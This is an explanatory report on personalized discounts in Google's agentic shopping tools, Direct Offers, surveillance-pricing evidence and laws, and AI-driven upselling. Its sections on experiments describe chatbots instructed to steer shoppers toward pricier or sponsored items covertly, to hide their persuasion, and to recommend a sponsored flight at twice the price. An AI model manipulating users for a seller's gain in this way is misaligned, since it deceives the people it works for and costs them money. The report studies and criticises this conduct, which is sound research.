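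## How personalized discounts can give shoppers different prices

Information about a shopper affects what that person pays only if a merchant or Google turns it into a price. Google forbids merchants to show higher prices on its pages than on their own sites, so the obvious method is a discount that only some people receive. A shopper who buys through Google can get a lower price than someone else in three ways:

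| Route | Who chooses the shoppers | Basis for the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic discount | Merchant | Cart contents, customer segment or promotional rules |
| Eligibility claim or loyalty price | Merchant, after checking the shopper's status | Membership, store card, student status and similar |
| Direct Offers | Google's AI, using offers from the merchant | "Shopper intent and market context" |

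Automatic discounts and eligibility claims are part of UCP. Direct Offers belongs to Google Ads, though Google has been connecting it to the UCP checkout since May 2026.

### Automatic discounts

The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Discount Extension*, the part of the specification that covers promotions, lets a merchant's server apply discounts without a code. These discounts can be based on "cart contents, customer segment, or promotional rules". In one familiar example of a cart-based discount from the specification, the merchant waives shipping on orders over $30, so anyone who spends enough qualifies.

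A customer segment is harder for a shopper to see or join. The extension doesn't define the term, so a segment could be first-time buyers, people who haven't ordered for six months, or people the merchant's software predicts will leave unless they get a discount.

The server's reply lists each discount with a title and an amount, and can mark it as automatic, which means the platform can't remove it. The extension presents the list as a way for platforms to explain discounts to shoppers, but the list has no field for the customer segment. A merchant could title a discount "Spring offer" even if only one group of customers received it.

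The list also contains only the discounts that the merchant applied. If one shopper gets 15% off and another gets nothing, the reply to the second shopper looks the same as a reply from a shop with no promotion. The extension recommends a warning when a discount code is rejected, because the shopper was expecting a lower price, but a shopper who never heard of a discount gets no warning.

Discount codes can also be limited to certain shoppers. The standard error messages include one for a shopper who hasn't logged in and another for a shopper who doesn't meet the eligibility criteria. A merchant could therefore email a code to selected customers and refuse it from everyone else.

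### Eligibility claims and loyalty prices

A discount based on an eligibility claim is easier to understand. In the specification's example, a shopper is buying two shirts for $50, and the platform tells the merchant that the shopper has a store card. The merchant's server recognizes the claim and adds a $2.50 discount labeled "Store Card 5% Off", which brings the total to $47.50.

The server marks this discount as provisional because it hasn't yet checked the card. The platform must show provisional discounts to the shopper, and the merchant must settle the claim before it completes the sale. If the claim fails, the merchant returns an error. The platform can then remove the claim and let the shopper continue at $50.

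Two people can therefore pay different prices for the same shirts, but the discount's title shows why. A shopper who sees the title can ask how to get the card.

The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Loyalty Extension* includes membership benefits in catalog searches as well as carts and checkouts. A platform can claim a membership for the shopper, or the merchant can recognize a member from a linked account. In one example, a $10 T-shirt costs a member $8.50 after a 15% discount. The sample bill then subtracts another $1.99 for free shipping, even though it already lists shipping as zero, for a total of $6.51. This looks like a mistake, and the total should be $8.50.

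Some loyalty prices have further conditions, such as a minimum purchase of $500 to get $10 off. The merchant must check the conditions before it applies the benefit, and should tell members if their cart total is too low to qualify. The extension also lets merchants forecast how many points a purchase will earn. According to the extension, showing the forecast helps "agents handle price objections", which seems to conflict with the agent's role, since it is supposed to be shopping on the buyer's behalf.

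Loyalty prices on Google are older than UCP. Prasad (2025), an August post by Google's senior director for retail ads, announced that retailers could show member-only prices in free and paid listings. The cosmetics chain Sephora used the feature to show signed-in shoppers discounts that depended on their loyalty tier, and clicks on those ads, as a share of views, rose by 20%. This increase doesn't measure whether Sephora's customers saved money overall.

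The Monos suitcase example in Pichai's launch speech combines a membership price with offers based on a customer's history. Suppose the suitcase costs $300, and a shopper can join the brand's loyalty program during the purchase and pay a "new member" price of $270. If every newcomer gets the same deal, this is an ordinary sign-up discount, and the merchant gains a member for $30. But Pichai said the protocol would let the merchant "personalize" the price, so the merchant could offer one newcomer $270 and another $285.

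The merchant could give returning customers their offers as automatic discounts by customer segment, and only the merchant would know the rule. A customer who bought a Monos bag last year might be offered the suitcase for $255, or might pay the full $300, $30 more than the newcomer, because the merchant expects loyal customers to buy anyway.

### How Direct Offers works and how it has grown

With Direct Offers, the merchant sets the discount but gives up much of the control over who sees it. *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed in an agentic shopping era* (Srinivasan, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks AI Mode for a stylish, easy-to-clean rug for a busy dining room. Google finds suitable rugs, and a retailer that sells one can add a special discount, labeled "Sponsored deal". The first participants included Petco, Samsonite, e.l.f. Cosmetics and Rugs USA.

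Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Direct Offers Ads & Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026) reproduced posts on X by Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers. She told merchants that they did not need to guess who needs a discount, because the AI would select when to offer one based on the shopper's intent and the state of the market. She also wrote that it would never "invent" a deal and would use only the merchant's verified product feed and uploaded promotional codes.

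Marvin described the goal as "incremental conversions", meaning sales that would not otherwise happen. This goal gives Google a reason to be selective about who gets a discount. A 20% discount for someone who was going to pay $100 anyway costs the merchant $20 and brings no additional sale. *Google’ New Direct Offers*, by the marketing agency Prudent Digital, concludes that the system should not show a discount to a person who is likely to pay full price, but should offer one when a shopper hesitates or is looking hard at a cheaper competitor. This is the agency's interpretation, not Google's documentation, but it follows from Marvin's stated goal.

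Google describes the recipients as shoppers who are "ready to buy", but they can still be hesitant. Srinivasan writes in the launch post that people are often ready to buy only if they are getting a great deal.

The pilot has grown since January. In *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*, a letter dated 11 February, Srinivasan (2026) promised to add loyalty benefits and product bundles to the original discounts. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), published on 20 May, named Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal as participants and said the travel companies Booking and Expedia would join.

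Google also announced in May that merchants would soon be able to upload discounts, giveaways and local coupons, list the eligible products and set limits. Google's Gemini model, rather than the merchant, would then put together a deal for the particular search. Search Engine Land's *Google expands Direct Offers with AI-generated bundles, native checkout and travel deals* (2026) described the results as personalized offers based on search intent.

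Marvin's assurance that the AI never invents a deal therefore needs qualifying, because although the merchant still supplies the parts of each deal, Gemini can choose how to combine them. Bundles also make prices harder to compare. If one shopper is offered the $300 suitcase with packing cubes for $310 and another is offered the suitcase alone for $280, it isn't obvious who has the better deal, and neither may know that the other offer exists.

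Google has also made the offers more prominent. They first appeared in a viewer for individual products and are now expanding into the AI Mode answer, according to *Direct Offers*, Google's product page for advertisers. Advertisers can set value limits to avoid overspending on deals.

The connection to UCP also dates from May. *A new generation of ads* says that Google has added UCP checkout to Direct Offers, while *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (Google, 2026), published on the same day, says that shoppers will "soon" be able to buy on the spot. Either way, Google plans to choose which shoppers get a discount, show them the offer and run the screen where they pay. On 7 October, *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions* (Adegbola, 2026) reported that Google was testing a new ad component for promotions targeted at shoppers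 who seem likely to buy.

### How a discount can accompany a price rise

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reprinted Google's assurance that Direct Offers cannot raise prices. Even if that is true of every offer, some shoppers could still end up paying more than before.

Suppose a shop sells a bag to everyone for $90. It then raises the list price to $100, on its own site and on Google, and uses Direct Offers to give half its shoppers 20% off.

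| | Everyone, before | Shoppers with the offer | Shoppers without the offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List price | $90 | $100 | $100 |
| Discount | None | $20 | None |
| Price paid | $90 | $80 | $100 |
| Change | | $10 less | $10 more |

If 100 people buy the bag, the shop takes in $9,000 both before and after the change, so the average price is still $90. Fifty people now pay $10 less and fifty pay $10 more. No price on Google is above the price on the shop's own site, and all Direct Offers did was take $20 off.

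A targeted discount makes it less risky for the shop to raise its list price, although Google could fairly answer that the shop, not Direct Offers, raised it. If the shop simply went from $90 to $100, it would risk losing customers who won't pay $100. With the discount, it can win many of them back while everyone else pays the new price.

In her February letter, Srinivasan wrote that Direct Offers lets a business tailor an offer "without changing what they offer everyone else". For example, a shop could keep a bag's regular price at $90 and let some people pay $80, which leaves nobody worse off. But Google's reply to Owens did not discuss how a merchant sets its list price. A shopper who sees a regular price of $100 and a sponsored discount can't tell whether the bag cost $90 last month.

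The sum depends on everyone still buying. That is most likely for products that only one shop sells, such as own-brand goods, because shoppers without an offer can't find the same bag elsewhere for $90.

### When targeted discounts help shoppers

Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges buyers different prices for the same thing and the difference doesn't come from costs. The term is neutral. Student tickets are an example, and many people who buy them wouldn't go at full price.

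Whether shoppers gain from personalized discounts depends on the price the shop would charge if it had to charge everyone the same. Suppose an item costs a shop $50, and the shop can price it at $100 or $80. All 100 potential customers would buy it at $80. The table compares a shop where 70 of them would also buy it at $100 with a shop where only 40 would.

| | 70 would pay $100 | 40 would pay $100 |
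| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit if everyone is charged $100 | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| Profit if everyone is charged $80 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Best single price | $100 | $80 |
| Profit at $100, with 20% off for the other shoppers | $4,400 | $3,800 |
| Result for shoppers | 30 more people buy, and nobody pays more | 40 people pay $20 more, and nobody pays less |

In the shop where 70 people would pay $100, the discount is good for shoppers. Without it, the price would be $100 and 30 people would not buy. In the shop where only 40 would pay that much, everyone would otherwise have paid $80, and the targeted discount lets the shop charge 40 of its customers more. The dividing line is 60 customers, because 60 sales at a profit of $50 earn the same $3,000 as 100 sales at a profit of $30.

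The shop makes more money in both cases, so a merchant's enthusiasm for Direct Offers doesn't show whether its customers benefit. Google's emphasis on additional sales is mildly encouraging, since shoppers do better when a discount brings in people who would not otherwise have bought. But Google can count the man's $80 purchase as an additional sale even if the shop would have charged everyone $80 without the tool.

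The example also assumes that the shop knows exactly who will pay $100. In practice, Google's AI will sometimes give the discount to someone who would have paid full price, and that person is $20 better off. This happens less often as the predictions become more accurate.

Targeted discounts can benefit shoppers when retailers compete. A shop that cuts its price for everyone earns less from its existing customers, but a targeted offer lets it go after a rival's customers more cheaply. If the rival responds with its own targeted offers, prices may fall for many shoppers. AI Mode could encourage this because it can show several retailers for one product. Even Owens (2026) accepted in her August testimony to the Senate, *Your Data, Their Profit*, that a shopping agent could in principle be "the most powerful tool for comparison shopping to date".

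Prices are harder to compare when many shoppers don't pay the listed price. A shopper who sees the same bag at $100 in one shop and $95 in another may buy from the second without learning that the first would have offered it for $80.

Targeted discounts may favor people with less money, who are more likely to hesitate over a price, but they also favor people with time to hesitate. Someone on a tight budget who needs a suitcase for tomorrow's flight could pay full price because they seem likely to buy without a discount, while a wealthy person who spends a week browsing gets 20% off.

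Many Americans seem willing to give up some savings to avoid this kind of pricing. Owens cites a May 2026 poll by her organization, Groundwork, and the polling group Data for Progress, in which 72% of respondents said they would accept smaller average discounts rather than give up personal data for pricing. Groundwork campaigns against surveillance pricing, so an independent poll would be stronger evidence.

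Owens also points out that personal prices were normal for thousands of years because buyers and sellers haggled. Fixed prices spread only in the nineteenth century, partly because Quaker merchants thought haggling was unfair and inefficient. Buyers who haggle, though, know they can ask for a better price, while a shopper in AI Mode who isn't shown an offer may not know that one existed.

### Evidence that sellers charge people different prices

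The most direct recent evidence is the Instacart investigation by Groundwork and its partners, which found price gaps of up to 23%. The investigation compared prices at the same store at the same time, so ordinary factors such as local costs or price changes during the day do not explain the gaps.

It is less clear that this was surveillance pricing. Instacart was running price experiments, and a company can do that by assigning prices at random, without knowing anything about the shoppers. The finding shows that an online seller can charge people different amounts for the same groceries at the same time, but it does not by itself show that Instacart used personal data to decide who paid more.

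Swant reported in January 2026 that the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had sent Instacart a letter demanding more details about the tests. Owens told the Senate in August that James had opened an investigation based on the research.

In 2024, the FTC began studying how firms such as JPMorgan and Mastercard use personal data to help sellers charge different prices, and its staff published research summaries in January 2025. According to Owens, the FTC obtained documents from companies that also included Accenture and McKinsey. The documents described tracking small movements, such as a shopper's cursor hovering over a "buy" button or drifting toward the exit. Companies could also infer a person's emotional state, willingness to pay and likely eligibility for food assistance.

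Owens also reports that the firms in the study, which sell pricing services, advertised revenue growth of 2% to 5% and margin increases of 1% to 4%. Higher revenue could come from charging existing customers more, selling to more customers, or both, so the figures don't show whether shoppers were worse off. The documents are good evidence that sellers can buy these tools, but weaker evidence of what shoppers paid.

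Other cases mostly involve location. A San Francisco news outlet found in 2025 that booking sites listed a New York hotel room on the same dates at more than $800 a night for users in San Francisco and $318 for users in Kansas City. Owens also cites a refrigerator that cost $449 on Lowe's website for users in Chicago and Los Angeles and $50 more in some other cities, though her source is a 2012 newspaper report.

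These cases are relevant to UCP because a platform can send a merchant the shopper's region and postal code before any purchase. Pricing by postal code can also have effects the seller did not intend. Owens cites a ProPublica investigation that found The Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged more for test preparation in ZIP codes with large Asian populations.

Accounts of some well-known cases differ. Owens says that Target's app charged more while a shopper was in the store's parking lot and less after the shopper drove away. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, says the allegation was that prices were lower in the parking lot than in the store. In both accounts, the price depended on the shopper's location. Smalley reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by several California district attorneys.

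Smalley writes that many people suspect grocery stores, airlines and ride-sharing companies of using surveillance pricing widely, but that "public evidence is limited". The grocery chain Kroger, for example, denies using it. The FTC's October 2026 orders could improve the evidence, because they require companies including Uber, DoorDash and major airlines to answer detailed questions about their methods.

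None of these investigations measured prices on UCP. A fair test would have several people in the same area request the same item from the same merchant at the same time. Some would buy as guests and others through linked accounts with different purchase histories. The testers could then compare item prices, applied discounts and final totals.

That test would miss Direct Offers, because Google's AI chooses who sees them before the merchant's server prepares a bill. To study them, researchers would need to ask AI Mode the same question from many Google accounts with different histories, and repeat the test to separate personal differences from random ones. They would also need to record the merchant's list price over several months to detect a rise like the one in the $90 example.

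Google could check this more easily than outsiders can. Warren (2026) asked the company in February what internal audits it would run to ensure that pricing by AI agents was not deceptive, predatory or discriminatory.

### New York's disclosure law and discounts from an agent

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. According to Swant, it requires companies to disclose when they use personal data, such as browsing history, location and inferred income, to set prices. It is unclear how disclosure would work when a discount reaches the shopper through an AI agent.

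Suppose a New Yorker asks for a suitcase in AI Mode, and the merchant's software gives her an automatic discount because of her past purchases. The merchant used her personal data to set the price, so the duty to disclose would most naturally fall on the merchant. UCP's discount list has no special field for a legal notice, but the merchant could put the notice in the discount's title or send it as a separate message.

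A second customer, whose purchase history did not earn him a discount, is a harder case. The same software processed his data and left his price at $300. If the law covers his purchase, he should see a notice too, even though his bill has no discount to attach it to. He would also benefit most from the notice, because he would learn that other people might be paying less.

Direct Offers divides the discount decision between two companies. The merchant sets a 20% discount without knowing who will see it, and Google chooses the recipients using what it knows about the shopper's intent. The merchant could therefore argue that it did not use personal data, and Google that it did not set a price. Whether either argument would succeed depends on how a court or the attorney general reads the law, but if both did, the shopper might not receive any notice.

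Swant also asked whether the law applies to prices that one machine sends to another and no human sees. Google's current checkout reduces this problem because the shopper reviews the order on a screen before paying. But a notice on that screen would come late if the agent had already compared several shops and discarded all but one. If cryptographic proof of authorization replaces the review screen, there may be no obvious place for a notice.

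State Senator Rachel May, who sponsored the New York law, did not tell Swant how it applies to features like Google's, and a spokesperson for James declined to provide specifics. Adam Moore, a sponsor of a Kentucky bill, told Swant that the business selling the product would have to comply even if it used another company's platform or AI tools.

### Bans in other places

Several states and cities have gone beyond requiring disclosure and banned surveillance pricing. Smalley reported on 13 November 2026 that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland had bans and that Seattle had enacted one in October. New Jersey's law, signed in July, applies to groceries and other household essentials, according to Owens. It covers data that companies collect online and through sensors and cameras in stores, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also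 halted new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). The New York City Council approved a ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. New York's state legislature had passed a similar ban in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 13 November. In August, a California lawmaker was still trying to get a ban through the legislature, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline* (2026). In Congress, Senators Ruben Gallego, Kirsten Gillibrand and Cory Booker have proposed a ban that would still allow loyalty discounts, and Representative Greg Casar has proposed banning individualized prices set by algorithms.

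How these bans treat discounts will matter most for UCP. New York City's bill exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", and the council's examples include loyalty programs and discounts for students and veterans. The store-card discount in UCP's specification would probably qualify, because the shopper can see what it is for. An automatic discount for an undisclosed customer segment would be much harder to call transparent. Direct Offers could have the same problem, because a shopper may see the discount without knowing why Google's AI showed it.

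## Recommending dearer products without changing a price

Laws against surveillance pricing regulate what a shop charges for a given product. A shopper can also spend more because an AI assistant steers them to a more expensive product, even if everyone pays the same price for each product. Suppose a shop sells three electric kettles, for $30, $45 and $80, and an $8 descaling powder. A shopper who would be happy with the $30 kettle asks the assistant for "a good kettle".

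| What the assistant does | What the shopper buys | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists all three kettles, cheapest first | $30 kettle | $30 |
| Lists the $45 kettle first | $45 kettle | $45 |
| Recommends the $80 kettle because it lasts longer | $80 kettle | $80 |
| Suggests the powder at checkout | $30 kettle and powder | $38 |
| Leaves out the $30 kettle | $45 kettle | $45 |

These suggestions can help the shopper. The $80 kettle may last three times as long, and the powder may be useful to someone with hard water. The shopper can also turn both down, because they know what they would pay otherwise. Leaving out the $30 kettle is harder for the shopper to resist, because they don't know it exists.

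In AI Mode, Google controls the selection and order of products, while the merchant can suggest extras from its own shop.

### The upsell module on the roadmap

Universal Commerce Protocol's *Roadmap* lists "native cross-sell and upsell modules" for such suggestions among its upcoming priorities. Cross-selling means suggesting an additional product, such as the descaling powder. The roadmap describes the modules as "capabilities for businesses to provide personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context", a line that Senator Warren quoted in part.

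Under this wording, merchants, not Google, would make the suggestions. If "user context" includes the free-text field for a shopper's intent, a merchant that learns someone wants "a gift under $50" could suggest a $48 item instead of a $25 one. The roadmap leaves open whether a platform would have to display these suggestions or label them.

The roadmap also includes a disclaimer that it "does not constitute a commitment to deliver specific features". There is no sign that UCP's developers had specified or released the module by early December 2026. UCP's documentation from late August still listed the module as upcoming, but this is weak evidence that it was unreleased, because the same page listed loyalty benefits as upcoming when the August version already contained a loyalty extension.

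The contents of the August version are better evidence. PPC Land's September guide to UCP lists extensions for delivery, discounts, consent, loyalty, split payments and proof of authorization, but none for upselling. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* describes the release as mostly about groceries, payments and preparations for restaurants and hotels. *Google Plans To Adopt UCP Draft Spec For AI Mode Hotel Booking* (Southern, 2026) reports that the next work to appear was a draft for booking hotels.

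Merchants don't have to wait for the official module, because any company can publish its own UCP extension under its own web domain without approval. The extension works wherever both the merchant and the platform support it, so a large retailer and a platform could agree on an upselling function between themselves.

Google already sells AI upselling outside UCP. On the day UCP launched, *A new era of agentic commerce is here* (Tharp and Kantak, 2026) advertised a food-ordering agent from Google's cloud business that offers restaurants such as Papa Johns "intelligent upselling". A customer who orders through a restaurant's own app can at least guess that the assistant works for the restaurant.

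### Whose interest a recommendation serves

In AI Mode, it is harder to tell whose interests the assistant serves. Shoppers want the best product for their money, and merchants want to sell products that earn a good profit. Google wants shoppers to come back, but also wants merchants to buy ads. These interests often coincide, since a buyer disappointed by a kettle may return it for a refund and trust Google less.

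A shop's interests conflict with the shopper's when two products would both satisfy the shopper but one is more profitable. If a shop earns $8 on a $30 kettle and $25 on an $80 one, it can afford to spend about three times as much on advertising to sell the expensive kettle. Google sells ads by auction, so its ads could favor high-margin products even if nobody at Google intended to promote them.

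In January, PPC Land reported that Gemini matched products to the meaning of a shopper's request, not to payments from merchants. Google introduced shopping ads in AI Mode on 11 February, soon after UCP, and by May the sponsored listings there had become hard to tell from unpaid recommendations, according to PPC Land.

A shopper at a store shelf sees the $30 kettle near the $80 one, but a shopper using an assistant may see only the products it mentions. Google's January defense, that upselling is ordinary retail practice and the user decides, is fair but doesn't address this difference.

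In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) call AI recommenders "potent choice architects", meaning that how they present options influences decisions. In a later article about this work, they point out that shoppers used to get search results, reviews and ads from separate places and could decide how much to trust each. A chatbot merges them into a single account of what to buy.

The comparison with a shelf makes shops look slightly better than they are, because a shop also decides what to stock. Shoppers can also ask an AI for something cheaper, and may get offers from several retailers at once. Whether AI Mode is worse for shoppers than the alternatives therefore depends on what it shows them.

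### Prices in AI Mode and ordinary search

The best available data come from Productrise, a company that sells product tracking for Google Shopping. From 9 to 31 August 2026, it ran the same product searches in AI Mode and in ordinary Google Search in the US and the UK. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Prices Differ From Product Carousel For Same Items*, the "Popular products" carousel in ordinary search showed an average of 27.8 products, while AI Mode showed 3.9. PPC Land reports that the median listing cost $149 in AI Mode and $100 in ordinary search, though the gap is partly because the two showed different products.

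Productrise also compared identical products that appeared in both places on the same day. The first price in AI Mode was 21.6% higher on average, but the breakdown is less dramatic:

| First price in AI Mode, compared with the carousel | Share of matched products | Median difference | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 61.9% | None | None |
| Higher | 26.1% | 22.2% | 88.5% |
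| Lower | 12.0% | 7.8% | 11.9% |

The typical product cost the same in AI Mode and the carousel. A few extreme price gaps raised the average, including cases where AI Mode showed a new item and the carousel showed a used one. If every gap had equaled the median for its group, AI Mode would have been only about 5% more expensive on average. Still, when the two prices differed, AI Mode was more expensive about twice as often as it was cheaper.

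The first seller also differed for 49.6% of the matched products. A shopper can therefore see a higher price in AI Mode because Google listed a more expensive seller first, even if no seller raised its price.

Google told the news site Futurism that it had not verified the findings and that both kinds of results use the same Shopping Graph. It also said, correctly, that shoppers can easily click on a product to compare prices across retailers. That may limit the damage. Brodie Clark, an SEO consultant, said that in his experience the retailer with the lowest price eventually gets the click. Productrise didn't record clicks or purchases, so its data can't be used to check his claim.

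Hugo Huijer, Productrise's founder, concluded that "the cheapest price is less of a factor in AI Mode". The data fit that conclusion but don't show what Google weighs instead, which could be better reviews or more complete product information. The study also did not test whether different people see different products, so it is not evidence of the *personalized* upselling that Owens described.

### Experiments with shoppers

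Researchers had shown before UCP that chatbots could influence purchases. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) found that a chatbot could shift people's preferences without their noticing. Later experiments measured spending and tested whether disclosure protects shoppers.

Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. They randomly assigned each person to ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT told to steer buyers toward more expensive products within the budget.

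People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the customized ChatGPT, at more than €1 on average. Zac and Gal found no meaningful difference in the Amazon ratings of what people bought. The participants did not detect the steering, even though some of it was blatant. One chatbot, for example, suggested "something that feels a little more premium" to a person looking for a black T-shirt.

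Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini had no instructions to sell expensive clothes. Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the chatbots' tendency to recommend well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favors bestsellers. If they are right, an AI can raise spending even when no advertiser or conflict of interest is involved.

This experiment resembles AI Mode in some ways, since people spent real money and one group used Gemini. But participants used a general chatbot and then bought on Amazon, without Google's product cards or price comparisons. The groups were also small, at about 66 people each. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, since a shirt could last twice as long as a cheaper one and have the same rating.

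In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger test on sponsored products. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the US to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. They randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so a person who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some people used a search page and others a chatbot powered by one of five models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

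| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the percentage of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

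Switching from search to chat made no significant difference by itself. Instructing the chatbots to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five models. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them perfunctorily. A chatbot can therefore mention the cheaper kettle and still make it easy to overlook.

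Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers conclude that persuasion had created real conviction. That is possible, but most people in every group took the dollar, so many may not have cared much which book they had picked. They might be harder to persuade when choosing an $800 laptop.

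The experiment's layout was close to AI Mode's, with a conversation next to a row of products. Sponsored listings in AI Mode most resemble the version with neutral descriptions, where the effect was small. The 61.2% result would apply only if Google or a merchant's chatbot instructed the AI to promote particular products. The sponsored books were chosen at random, not for their high prices, so the experiment shows that AI can change what people choose but not that it makes them spend more.

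### Whether disclosure protects shoppers

Warnings and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Google's "Sponsored deal" label has the same problem if the text around a deal is persuasive, because the label identifies the ad but not the reasoning that favors it.

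In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested a different disclosure in an experiment where people invested in one of two fictitious funds. Both funds tracked the same index, but the first took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the second took 6 units and 3%. If the index doesn't change, a payment of 100 units leaves 89.18 in the first fund and 91.18 in the second. For a payment of 40 units, the first fund is better.

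Each person therefore had one correct choice, which is not true of clothes or books. Without advice, 63.7% chose correctly. The others received advice from someone, or something, with the task of promoting one fund:

| Adviser | Chose correctly when the adviser promoted the better fund | Chose correctly when the adviser promoted the worse fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
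| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot steered people more effectively than the human advisers did, in both directions. Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference, but the disclosure was incomplete. Investors learned that the bank could earn a bonus from their decision but not which fund would earn it, so they couldn't tell which way the advice was biased.

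Greubel and colleagues chose an unfamiliar product with confusing fees, which makes people rely on advice more than they would for a kettle. Their experiment had only two options and no product photos or reviews, so it resembles AI Mode less than the bookshop does. It may be more relevant to complicated purchases, such as phone contracts or insurance. The experiment also shows how much an AI can help when it promotes the right product.

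Laws on personalized pricing probably wouldn't cover this kind of steering. The FTC's proposed policy statement of 19 August 2026, for example, concerns undisclosed personalized prices, but a shopper who buys the $80 kettle pays its normal price. Zac and Gal suggest that regulators could treat covert steering as an unfair practice or require AI advisers to act in the user's interest. Salvi and colleagues propose keeping recommendations separate from commercial goals and having outsiders audit the instructions that companies give their models.

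### How far Google's assistants behave this way

Many models will promote a worse deal if a company instructs them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues tested 23 leading models, and most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after gentle prompting. No shoppers took part, so the test measured what the models recommended, not the effect on sales.

Google's assistants are less pushy than ChatGPT in their wording. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 chatbot answers to product questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google Search. The study did not cover AI Mode. An assistant can also steer shoppers without naming a favorite, by leaving out cheaper products.

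There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *From Prompt to Purchase*, a 2026 analysis of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them, found that AI assistants can move users toward brands they had shown no earlier interest in. Switching brands may or may not cost the shopper more.

Shoppers can also protect themselves, with less effort than regulators would need. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table probably helps because it puts the prices side by side. It helps less if the assistant has already left out the $30 kettle, so shoppers may also want to ask for the cheapest suitable products.

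## Google's rule against prices above the merchant's own site

When Google denied in January that its tools would overcharge people, it relied mainly on its rule that merchants may not show a higher price on Google than on their own site. The rule predates UCP by several years and comes from the policies of Merchant Center, where it also applies to ordinary shopping ads and free listings.

UCP itself does not forbid merchants from charging more than they do on their own sites. It only recommends that the price at checkout match the price in the merchant's feed, so another company could build a shopping assistant on UCP and allow higher prices there. This distinction is theoretical for most merchants because, as Rijo points out, Google's version of UCP is the only one they are likely to encounter.

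### How Google checks prices

Google compares the price in a merchant's feed with the price on the landing page, the page that opens when a shopper clicks a listing. It also compares the landing page price with the checkout price on the merchant's site.

According to Google's *How to fix* guide to mismatched product prices, the price in the feed must exactly match the price on the landing page. This is stricter than the rule in Google's post on X, since a lamp listed at $95 on Google and $100 on the shop's site would also be a mismatch. Googlebot, the program Google uses to read websites, routinely visits landing pages. If the prices don't match, Google may remove the lamp from ads and free listings, and may suspend the merchant's account. Googlebot returns within hours or days and restores the lamp if the prices match.

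Many mismatches are accidents. A shop may end a sale on its website before it updates its feed, or show a price in euros while the code behind the page still gives it in dollars.

Google's reviewers also check sites by hand. According to Google's *How to fix* guide to inconsistent feeds and landing pages, they email the merchant a deadline and examples of the affected products. Sometimes Google removes the products immediately. A merchant who then fails a review has to wait seven business days before requesting another.

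On 6 April 2021, Google began enforcing its requirement that prices at checkout match those on the landing page. If a review found a higher price at checkout, the merchant had 28 days to correct it before risking suspension. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Googlebot can add items to a shopping cart to check prices automatically. In its *How to fix* guide to checkout prices, Google tells merchants to include service and handling charges in the shipping cost or the product price, so a shop can't advertise a $100 lamp and add an undeclared $7 service fee at checkout.

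All of these checks rely on the merchant's website. In a UCP purchase, the merchant's server sends the price directly to Google, and the shopper may never open the website. Google promised in its post that no price "on Google" would be higher than the site's, which should include UCP prices. Google receives both the feed and the bill, so it could compare their prices automatically, but the guides don't describe such a check.

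### Personal prices, memberships and coupons

In its guide to inconsistent feeds, Google tells merchants not to change the price on a landing page because of a shopper's location, cookies, browser, device "or any other factor". Taken literally, this forbids surveillance pricing on the landing page of any product listed on Google. Google's post on X didn't address shops that show different prices to different visitors on their own sites, and this rule would have been a much better answer to Owens than the one Google gave.

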